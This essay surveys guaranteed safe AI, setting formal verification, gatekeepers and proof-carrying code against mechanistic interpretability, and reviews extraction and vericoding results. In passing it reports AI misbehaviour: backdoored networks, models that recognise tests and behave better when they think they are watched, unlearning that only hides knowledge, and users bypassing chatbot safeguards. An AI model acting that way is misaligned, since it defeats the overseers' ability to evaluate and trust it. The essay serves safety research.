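# Guaranteed safe AI proponents on interpretability and formal verification

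## What is guaranteed safe AI, and what does it ask of a neural network?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that equip an AI system with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The strongest guarantee is a mathematical proof that, within a stated model of the world, the system cannot cause a specified kind of harm. A weaker guarantee puts an upper limit on the probability of that harm. These approaches address a problem with neural networks, which most modern AI systems use. Engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure, but they do not write the rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers, in the larger systems) until the outputs are good. The finished network may perform very well, but nobody fully understands how it arrives at its outputs, so nobody can promise how it will behave in a new situation.

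The earlier of the two founding papers is *Provably Safe Systems* (September 2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research. They objected that many of their colleagues seemed resigned to treating advanced AI as "inscrutable black boxes". They proposed building powerful AI, and much of the infrastructure around it, to provably satisfy requirements that humans have written down.

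The name came eight months later with *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published on 10 May 2024. Its seventeen authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Joar Skalse, two of the best-known researchers in AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and David Dalrymple, who was then directing a research programme on the subject at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The paper came out of the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, held in Berkeley three weeks earlier, which brought together scientists who had reached similar ideas independently. Their separate starting points probably explain why the paper's definition is loose enough to fit quite different views of neural networks.

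### Explanations and proofs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what computation a neural network performs by studying its internal activity and weights. A researcher who studies a network that manages a power grid might report that one group of its artificial neurons tracks the evening peak in demand, and support this by switching those neurons off and observing that the network's decisions get worse. Tegmark and Omohundro call this work artificial neuroscience. Unlike ordinary neuroscientists, its practitioners can see the activity of every neuron and the strength of every connection.

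Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as a model describes it, meets a precisely stated requirement. For the same grid, a proof might establish that no output of the network can overload a line, provided the grid behaves as modeled. A test covers only the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every case the model allows. But the proof doesn't cover cases outside the model, and it establishes only the requirement as written. It also wouldn't explain how the network works. Such an explanation, even if true, would not rule out a rare input on which the network fails. Engineers have used formal verification for decades on chip designs and critical software. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code and proofs took people "gargantuan effort" to produce.

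Proponents think AI could take over this effort because proofs are much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can be extremely hard, while checking one is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An AI that nobody trusts can therefore do the searching, because the checker rejects the result if the AI makes a mistake or cheats. People have to understand the checker and the requirement, but they don't have to follow the proof, which may be far too long for anyone to read.

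### The three parts of the guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al.) defines the field by three components. A world model is a mathematical description, separate from the AI itself, of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the AI or its output meets the specification, relative to the world model.

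The world model is the least familiar of these, and Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, explains why the others cannot do without it. A specification that mentions only an AI's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, for instance that a tiny change to an image never changes the label that the AI gives it. It cannot express physical safety, because harm happens in the world, and the specification then has no terms for the world. Dalrymple writes the guarantee he is after roughly like this:

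for every condition C in the family I: Pr(the system, running in C, does something unsafe) ≤ p

The probability covers chance events whose odds people can estimate, such as a component failing. The words "for every" cover uncertainty that nobody can put odds on, so the modellers only list the conditions they consider plausible, and the bound has to hold even in the worst of them.

A gatekeeper is a checkpoint that lets an AI's output take effect only after it has passed verification. The term comes from Dalrymple's thesis, which also names balancing electricity grids as a candidate for an early demonstration.

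In an invented example of that kind, a power line has a limit of 100 megawatts (MW) and carries 90. An AI proposes when to charge large batteries that draw on the line, and a gatekeeper checks each proposal before anything switches on. The specification requires the load to stay at or below 100 MW. In the world model, other demand may rise by up to 4 MW in the next step. The AI proposes to add 5 MW. The verifier computes the worst case, 90 + 5 + 4 = 99 MW, and the gatekeeper approves. If the AI had proposed 8 MW, the worst case would have been 90 + 8 + 4 = 102 MW, and the gatekeeper would have refused. Neither the verifier nor the gatekeeper examines the AI's neural network, so the arithmetic would be the same if a random number generator had made the proposals.

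The guarantee depends on the 4 MW figure. If demand can jump by 12 MW, the line may reach 107 after the approved proposal. The approval would then be wrong even though the proof was valid, because the proof relied on a world model that did not match the grid.

A real gatekeeper would also have to look more than one step ahead. After the approved proposal, the line may stand at 99 MW, and a further rise of 4 MW would overload it even if the AI added nothing more. Dalrymple describes a known remedy that pairs the AI with a simple backup controller. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup would still very likely be able to return the system to safety afterwards. If certification fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the verifier has already certified at the previous step that it can very likely recover. Suppose that on the invented line the backup can cut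 10 MW of load within one step. If the load then rises by 4 MW from 99 MW, the cut brings it down to 93 MW. The safety argument is by induction, since the backup can recover the system at the start and every action the gatekeeper approves preserves that ability.

The choice of specification matters as much as the arithmetic. In a sample specification, Dalrymple allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. If a rule of that form were applied to the line, the 12 MW surge would not count against the AI, because 90 + 12 already exceeds the limit. A 7 MW surge would count, because the line reaches 102 MW with the batteries charging but only 97 MW without them. Under the flat limit of 100 MW, both are violations. A verifier can prove compliance with either rule, but people have to choose which rule to use.

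### What the network has to be

If a gatekeeper checks each action as the network proposes it, the network only has to propose actions good enough that the gatekeeper is not constantly refusing them. The verifier has to finish checking each action before that action is due.

Dalrymple's thesis gives more space to a check made before deployment. AI systems search for a proof that a whole trained controller satisfies the specification under every listed condition, and people deploy the controller only if a proof checker accepts the result. The proof treats the network as a mathematical function, so nobody needs to understand how it works. Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, now directs the programme, and in May 2026 she wrote the second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which considers a neural network that controls a power grid. She writes that a direct proof that such a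 network keeps the grid stable may be out of reach, and suggests training a second object, called a certificate, to establish stability instead. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function. It assigns a number to every state of the grid, lowest at the state that the operators want, and if the number falls at every step, the grid has to settle towards that state. One can check that the number always falls without knowing why the network acts as it does. The network must still be simple or regular enough for such proofs to succeed, and Dalrymple would retrain, prune or compress it to that end.

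Either way, Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors want people to be able to understand the world model, though they hold that a guarantee can stand "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". Dalrymple goes further in his own thesis and requires teams of humans to audit the world model, because every certificate assumes that the model describes the world correctly. Any error the auditors miss carries over into the guarantee, as happened with the 4 MW.

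Progress towards the gatekeeper has been mixed since then. ARIA has put £59m into the programme, according to its *Funded projects* page. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had dropped the plan to pay a dedicated team for the machine-learning work because leading AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive anyway. The £18m set aside for that team went to verification tools instead. Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is now less likely to come in time. The programme is still building the parts that a gatekeeper would need, but its first applications are in cybersecurity.

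### Code in place of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro take a more radical view, which they acknowledge is controversial. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy "will generally not be neural networks", because the insides of language models look far too messy for easy formal verification. Neural networks would still be used to find algorithms, write programs and search for proofs. The deployed systems would be proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification.

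In proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, the recipient of a program specifies what it must and must not do. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it meets the specification, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. Early uses were modest, such as type safety, which stops a program from treating text as a number, for example. Tegmark and Omohundro want an AI to be the supplier. The method attracts them because the recipient does not have to trust the supplier, and the AI may be cleverer than its users and hostile to them. Humans would still write the specification, with AI's help.

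None of this helps if someone can run other software, so they also call for provably compliant hardware. A compliant graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, would run a program only after checking its proof. Sensors would detect attempts to open or alter the chip and trigger a process that erases its cryptographic keys. Manufacturers already sell chips with secure compartments for keys, but proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack is on the proponents' own list of unsolved problems.

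The two papers overlap more than this contrast suggests, which is unsurprising because two people signed both. Tegmark and Omohundro also write that even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, which is effectively a gatekeeper. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes, as an alternative route, policies that people can interpret, where a policy is the rule by which an AI chooses its outputs. The papers differ on where an opaque network may remain. Behind a gatekeeper, it could choose actions for a live power grid for years. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, it would generally stay in the laboratory. Unless an AI can write the replacement program directly, researchers or their tools would have to extract, as code, whatever the network learned that made it useful, which is much harder than explaining the network.

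## Why do its proponents think inspecting a network is not enough?

The proponents' basic objection is that examining a network, whether by testing it or by studying its internals, can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. They still want interpretability research to continue. Tegmark, for example, is a co-author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), as is Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The dispute is over how much an inspection that finds no faults should reassure anyone.

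### Finding faults and ruling them out

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors argue at length that testing a network is not enough, but they don't argue the same at length about inspecting one. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could plant a backdoor in a network, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and make it cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

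Testing produces numbers, but they can be weaker evidence than they seem. If a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to intervene, the authors accept that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is generous, because if failures occur at random, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The authors worry more that driving conditions will change. Human drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars, which would make the test miles unrepresentative.

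Proponents cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers gained an understanding of structures, not machine-checked proofs, so the precedent supports interpretability about as well as it supports formal verification.

The authors grant that interpretability could give tighter bounds on failure rates. Safety engineers use fault trees, which break a possible failure down into the component failures that would cause it. If two independent components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². For example, two independent detectors that each miss one dangerous input in 1,000 would both miss one in a million. The authors suggest that a similar calculation might work inside a single network if researchers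 could split its internal representations into parts.

The formula holds only if the two detectors fail independently. If one odd kind of input defeats both and turns up once in 10,000 cases, the joint failure rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate the formula gives. Parts of one network learn from the same data and pass their results to one another, so it would be hard to show that they fail independently.

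The authors state directly that interpretability gives weaker assurance than proof, but only briefly, in their conclusion. One likely reason it gives weaker assurance is that researchers can identify only a small part of what a network represents. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that its researchers had found over 30 million "features" (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts people recognise) in one medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at about 3% at best. An auditor who found no sign of deception in that 3% would still know little about the rest.

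Amodei answers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that someone who understands a model's mechanism can "in principle" deduce what it would do in a situation that nobody can test, much as a watchmaker may open a watch that still keeps time and see that it will soon break.

Inspection has also exposed faults in the tests themselves. Amodei reports that a test model behaved worse when Anthropic's interpretability researchers altered its internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. *Returning to the Neuron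 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

These results are valuable, and a developer who looked only at behaviour could easily have missed them. But they all identify faults, and the proponents never doubted that inspection could do that. To rule faults out, researchers would have to do in practice what Amodei says is possible "in principle". They would need a complete account of the mechanism and would have to reason from it about every situation the model might encounter, which would be close to a proof.

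### A scale for verifiers

The authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Runs improvised tests (1) or a standard set of tests (2) |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random, to cover more cases |
| 4 | Searches automatically for inputs that fool the system, guided by its responses |
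| 5 | Runs the same search, guided also by the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Would cover every possible input if it ran forever (6), and starts where trouble is most likely (7) |
| 8 | Can also calculate, after a finite time, how much it has not covered |
| 9 | Establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can set at zero relative to the world model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

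Proponents think strong guarantees start at level 8. The level 6 guarantee of eventually covering every input is of little use for a language model. Such models read text as tokens, or word fragments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. A verifier that tried these one at a time could accurately calculate how many it had not covered, but that would always be practically all of them. A useful guarantee requires an argument that covers a great many inputs at once.

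Mechanistic interpretability fits awkwardly on this scale. A level 5 search, which software engineers call white-box fuzzing, tries flipping structures inside the network to see whether anything goes wrong, without requiring anyone to understand them. A correct explanation of how the network computes has no level of its own, though it might supply an argument that covers many inputs at once. Proponents note that formal tools work better on simplified descriptions of a network when these are modular and interpretable. The scale also doesn't account for how likely each method is to succeed. For a large language model, a level 5 search that can be run this year may do more good than an unattainable level 9 proof.

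### Diagnosis, improvement and guarantee

Tegmark and Omohundro set three goals for interpretability: to diagnose whether a system is trustworthy, to make it more trustworthy, and to guarantee that it is trustworthy. They expect to reach the third goal when tools can convert what a network has learned into verified code, and they offer no other way for interpretability to reach it.

A good reason to convert a network into a verified program is that the system's safety then no longer depends on whether engineers explained the network correctly. If they explain a network and then deploy it, the deployed system still contains whatever the explanation missed. If they instead deploy a program based on the explanation, with a proof that the program meets its specification, a mistake in the explanation may make the program worse at its job but cannot make it violate the specification.

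Interpretability researchers themselves mostly aim to diagnose and improve models. Amodei compares the ideal tool to an MRI scanner that a doctor uses before and after prescribing a drug. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's goal for 2027 was to "reliably detect most model problems". In an early trial, one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some of them with interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but the searchers knew there was something to find. Even if Anthropic meets its goal, detecting most problems would not guarantee that a model is safe. By January 2026 Amodei was presenting interpretability as one of several independent defences, alongside better training, monitoring and legislation.

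Nanda is more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that he now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Nanda said in the interview that developers need "a portfolio of different things". He has come to favour probes, which are simple detectors that read a network's internal activity. He doesn't expect interpretability to detect deception reliably, because its tools also make errors. But he thinks it is worth having as an additional check, because those errors differ from the errors of ordinary tests.

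His team has acted on this view. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems on which they can measure progress. They had been disappointed by the results of the ambitious work, including their own.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model never puts into words. Part of the reason is urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning internally and the team fears that people who read only the outputs and written reasoning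 will catch less.

Some interpretability researchers have kept their ambitious goals. Much of the pessimism in the field came from superposition, the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the evidence for it. They had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network that the early field studied closely. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

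If he is right, diagnosis becomes much easier, and converting a network into code probably does too, but a guarantee would still have to cover the exceptions. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire. Their appendix includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode in which it fires for tornadoes. A short description could easily leave out that mode, but a proof of safety would have to cover it, even if it seems harmless.

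Some requirements may be impossible to guarantee without interpretability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying compliance would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, and no model of the outside world can provide that.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that a system without a safety proof is dangerous as a matter of logic. They start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is a different result from his more famous incompleteness theorems. Logicians call any structure in which a set of axioms holds a "model" of those axioms. The theorem states that if something is true in every model of the axioms, then a finite proof derives it from them. Equivalently, if no proof exists, the statement is false in at least one model. Since even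 the largest computer has a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro reason as follows:

no proof of safety exists → some way to violate safety exists → a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it

If that AI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, they add, it will exploit the flaw.

The first step is correct for a finite machine with a complete description, and showing this doesn't require Gödel's work. One could list every state the machine can reach. Any unsafe state on the list would be the violation, and a list with no unsafe states would prove that the machine is safe.

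The list may be too long to write out, however. A memory of just 300 bits has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some systems could therefore be perfectly safe even though nobody will ever write down the proof. The theorem is about whether a proof exists, so it gives no reason to distrust a network just because people have failed to find one.

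The second step is weaker, because a violation may be possible but too hard to find in practice. Suppose a random 256-bit key locks a computer, and the requirement is that nobody without the key ever gets in. This requirement cannot be proved, because an intruder could guess the key. But an intruder who made 10^18 guesses a second for the age of the universe would have less than one chance in 10^41 of succeeding. Cryptographers handle such cases by proving limits on what an attacker with bounded computing power can achieve, usually assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Such a result is closer to a level 9 bound on the probability of failure than to a proof that failure is impossible.

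Finally, the theorem applies to a formal description, which may leave out something physical. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro's warning about adversaries remains reasonable. Anyone who deploys a system because its flaws seem hard to find is assuming that an opponent of unknown ability won't find them, and Tegmark and Omohundro add that the opponent could also manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. This is a strong reason to want proofs, but it falls well short of supporting their paper's subtitle, *The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (artificial general intelligence). In the text they soften the claim, first to "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk, and then to what "may be" the only guaranteed solution. The last version is easy to defend,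 because hardly anything except a proof would count as a guarantee in their sense.

By contrast, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which both men wrote with co-authors, recommends a portfolio with several layers of protection at once. It calls for investment in both cheap evaluations and ambitious proofs, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. It adds that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only route to a quantitative guarantee. This is close to Nanda's position. The remaining disagreement is about whether any layer can come close to certainty, which Nanda doubts is possible against a superintelligence.

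Stuart Russell leans more towards demanding proof. Tegmark and Omohundro credit him with making a strong case for proof-carrying code. According to the 2024 paper he co-authored, developers of sufficiently dangerous systems must demonstrate that those systems are safe, but the network may stay opaque as long as the verifier can still check that the system is safe.

### Chess rules and chess players

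The other route in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is to extract a readable policy from the network and prove guarantees about it directly, without a separate world model. The paper suggests that this may be harder, because a policy can be more complex than the world it acts in. For example, the rules of chess are simpler than any policy that plays chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them.

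But chess is a favourable example because people invented its rules, which are short, exact and complete. A thermostat's whole policy, by contrast, may be to switch the heating on below 19°C, while an accurate model of the house would have to include the draughts, the weather and whether people leave windows open. The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They would instead have the world model specify a range of things people might do, and the verifier would have to allow for all of them.

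Simple rules don't guarantee simple proofs. The rules of chess are easy to learn, but a proof that a particular program never loses would have to account for every reply an opponent could make. The comparison between the world model and the policy is about which one people can more easily read and check.

The authors call this an empirical question and expect the answer to depend on the domain. Their guess looks good for a power grid, since engineers already have equations for the lines and generators, and nobody has an equally clear account of a large network trained to run them. It looks less certain for a household robot, whose surroundings include people, pets and stray objects. In either case, it is hard to judge how complex a readable policy would be until somebody extracts one.

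## Can a trained network be rewritten as code that can be proved correct?

Researchers have turned some very small networks into short programs and proved one of the programs correct. AI systems can also write many ordinary programs together with proofs. Neither result is close to replacing a language model with verified code, which Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would eventually require.

### Learning and execution

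Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because they can learn, but that they aren't needed to execute what they have learned. A small change to a network's weights makes a small change to its output, so a training procedure can calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. A search through possible Python programs can't be guided this way, because changing one character usually breaks a program instead of slightly improving it. Once training ends, the network is a fixed calculation, and they see no reason why conventional software couldn't perform it as efficiently. They expect no loss of performance, and perhaps a gain, since older methods beat networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known data points.

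A trained network is already a program that multiplies and adds a very long list of numbers, so anyone can write it out in Python with the weights as constants. That version would perform exactly as well as the network but would be just as hard to verify. The plan therefore requires that what the network has learned can be written as code with far fewer parts, or at least with parts that people and proof tools can handle separately.

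Rewriting a network as provable code is plausible for some kinds of knowledge. A few lines of code can replace a network that has learned to add, and memorised facts could go into a database, perhaps an enormous one, with a simple structure. It is less clear whether this would work for skills such as detecting sarcasm, which may depend on millions of small regularities with no short summary. Compressing the knowledge in a network of 100 billion weights a thousandfold would still leave 100 million numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro cite early findings that language models reuse similar circuits and sometimes split into modules. These findings suggest that some compression is possible, but they don't show that networks can be compressed enough to be verified. The chess comparison in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a skilled policy may be complex even when the rules are simple.

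Tegmark and Omohundro propose two ways to get the code. The first is to have an AI write it directly, much as a physicist can write equations that express an intuition about how objects fall. But they worry that an AI able to express all its tacit knowledge this way might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control, in which case the method would arrive too late. In the second approach, another AI studies the first AI's trained network and extracts the algorithm from it.

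### Extracting a program from a network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, ran an early test of extraction in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their system, MIPS, converts recurrent networks into Python without human help. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a "hidden state", a few numbers that serve as its memory. At each step it calculates a new hidden state from the old one and the next item, then calculates an output from the new hidden state.

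MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. Many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour, so MIPS can then replace the network's weights with a simpler set without changing what the network does. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

Next, MIPS looks for bits or integers in the hidden states. If the states form four tight clusters, they may represent two bits. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then converts the network's behaviour into tables that list the next state and the output for each case. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python loop.

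On a benchmark of 62 small tasks, such as adding binary numbers or reporting the item three places back, MIPS solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and neither solved 19. GPT-4 Turbo had learned from a vast amount of human code, but it saw only a short example of each task, while MIPS's networks trained on tens of millions of examples. The team had also discarded every task that its networks failed to learn perfectly, so the 32 successes measure how often MIPS can extract a program from a network that has learned its task.

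Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons for the failures. In some networks the hidden states were too noisy or distorted, so a few table entries were wrong and no simple formula fitted the table, though a person looking at it could often guess the rule. Other networks computed with continuous quantities, which MIPS could not express as bits or integers. This happened when a network had to track which number had appeared most often in a list.

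Network size may also have mattered. Every network that MIPS converted successfully had a hidden state of at most seven numbers, and MIPS failed on all five tasks whose networks needed more. Some of the programs it did produce were hard to read. Its program for adding the last seven numbers in a list gives the right answers, but it uses seven interacting variables and constants such as 297 and 480, so few readers would recognise it as a sum.

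The clearest success was binary addition, where MIPS rediscovered the method that people use on paper. Its program starts with the lowest bits and keeps a carry. At each step, the output bit is 1 if an odd number of the three incoming bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 (binary 011) and 1 (binary 001), it proceeds as follows:

| Step | Carry in | Bit of 3 | Bit of 1 | Output bit | Carry out |
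|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output bits, read from the last to the first, are 100, which is binary for 4.

The team then translated this program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and added the statements the verifier needed. Dafny confirmed that the program adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. A computer could have tested all of these pairs, since there are only about a million. For 64-bit numbers there would be about 3 × 10^38 pairs, which only a proof could cover.

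The proof covers the extracted program and not the original network, so it is a guarantee only for people who run the program instead.

### Proving things about the network itself

Interpretability can also help people prove properties of a network that stays in use. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had a single layer and about 8,300 weights. They aimed to prove a minimum accuracy for each network over all possible inputs, using as little computation as possible.

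There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every one of them, which gives its exact accuracy but would be impractical for a larger network or longer lists. To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the networks solve the task. One part makes the network pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one. Another part copies whatever the network attends to.

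They used this understanding to cut down the cases they had to check. Because attention produces a weighted average, they could show that a network which is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers in them, is also right on the more varied lists built from the same numbers. Other proofs went further and replaced parts of the network with simple approximations, allowing for the worst error that each approximation could cause. The average results show what the shorter proofs cost:

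| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. If the researchers misunderstand the network, they get a weaker guarantee but never a false one, which is a protection ordinary explanations lack. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of similar length, so the method can also be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for that purpose and cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025.

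But 95.3% is a guarantee about average accuracy when every input is equally likely. The network could still fail on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an adversary would look for those. The method can handle measures other than accuracy, but someone would still have to find a proof tight enough to be useful.

The main obstacle was what the researchers called compounding structureless noise. After they had explained the important parts of a network, small irregular leftovers remained. These barely affected the answers in practice, but a proof that doesn't establish how they combine has to assume the worst case. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each push a score up or down by 1 point at random. Their total effect will usually be around 10 points, so they will almost never overturn a correct answer that leads by 50. But a proof with no information about how the parts interact must allow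 for an effect of 100 points, so it can't guarantee that the answer is correct.

When the researchers approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error they calculated was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks. As one remedy, they suggest settling for heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. These might work well for measuring performance, but they would give up the protection against rare and adversarial inputs that made proofs attractive to Tegmark and Omohundro.

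Converting a network into code avoids some of this difficulty, because the program can leave the noise out. But if some of the apparent noise was useful, the program would perform worse than the network. Neither experiment can show how often that would happen in a language model, which may have millions of times as many weights as these transformers.

### Letting an AI write the program

The direct route has advanced much faster. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, use "vericoding" for a task in which an AI receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications across Dafny, Verus (a tool for Rust) and Lean (a language for writing and checking mathematical proofs). Automated solvers fill in much of the routine reasoning in Dafny and Verus, while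 in Lean the AI has to supply more of the argument itself.

| Language | Specifications | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 17.9% |

The success rates cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and those for Lean also exclude one large set of tasks with weaker specifications. The models usually had five attempts at each task, and most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

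The Lean scores soon looked out of date. In a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Yao returned to 423 of the better Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in the original study. In nearly the same set-up, with reasoning switched off, the newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. Yao then let it reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% with up to ten calls to the model per task and 95.0% with up to 50. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model work more like a human programmer. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reached 96.8% on a code verification benchmark.

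Larger programs are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) built 43 Lean projects from real software, with 2,705 specifications, and gave AI agents 90 minutes per project to write and prove everything in it. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Even one unproved specification matters, because the code may violate it.

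Tegmark and Omohundro had expected AI to handle large proofs by splitting them up. If finding a proof of length n takes about 2^n steps, one proof of length 40 takes about a trillion, while two of length 20 take about two million together. The saving depends on finding a good place to split, which the agents struggled to do. Ye and colleagues found that successful agents built libraries of intermediate results and used them across many specifications. On the unfinished projects, agents tended to work on each specification separately and missed general facts required to prove several of them.

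The same study gives reason to doubt that verified code will perform as well as what it replaces. In five cases, an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler one that met the same specifications. The replacements were correct but less efficient, and the agents could prove more about them. A system that has to prove its own code correct has a reason to choose code that is easy to prove, even if it runs slowly.

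Vericoding also tests only part of Tegmark and Omohundro's first route. Most of its tasks involve writing the kind of program that people already know how to write, such as arithmetic on very large numbers. An AI that writes such a program and proves it correct has not turned its own ability to translate or hold a conversation into code. These results are good evidence that AI can help build the secure operating systems and other infrastructure in their plan, but much weaker evidence that verified code can replace the AI itself.

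### Finding proofs and choosing what to prove

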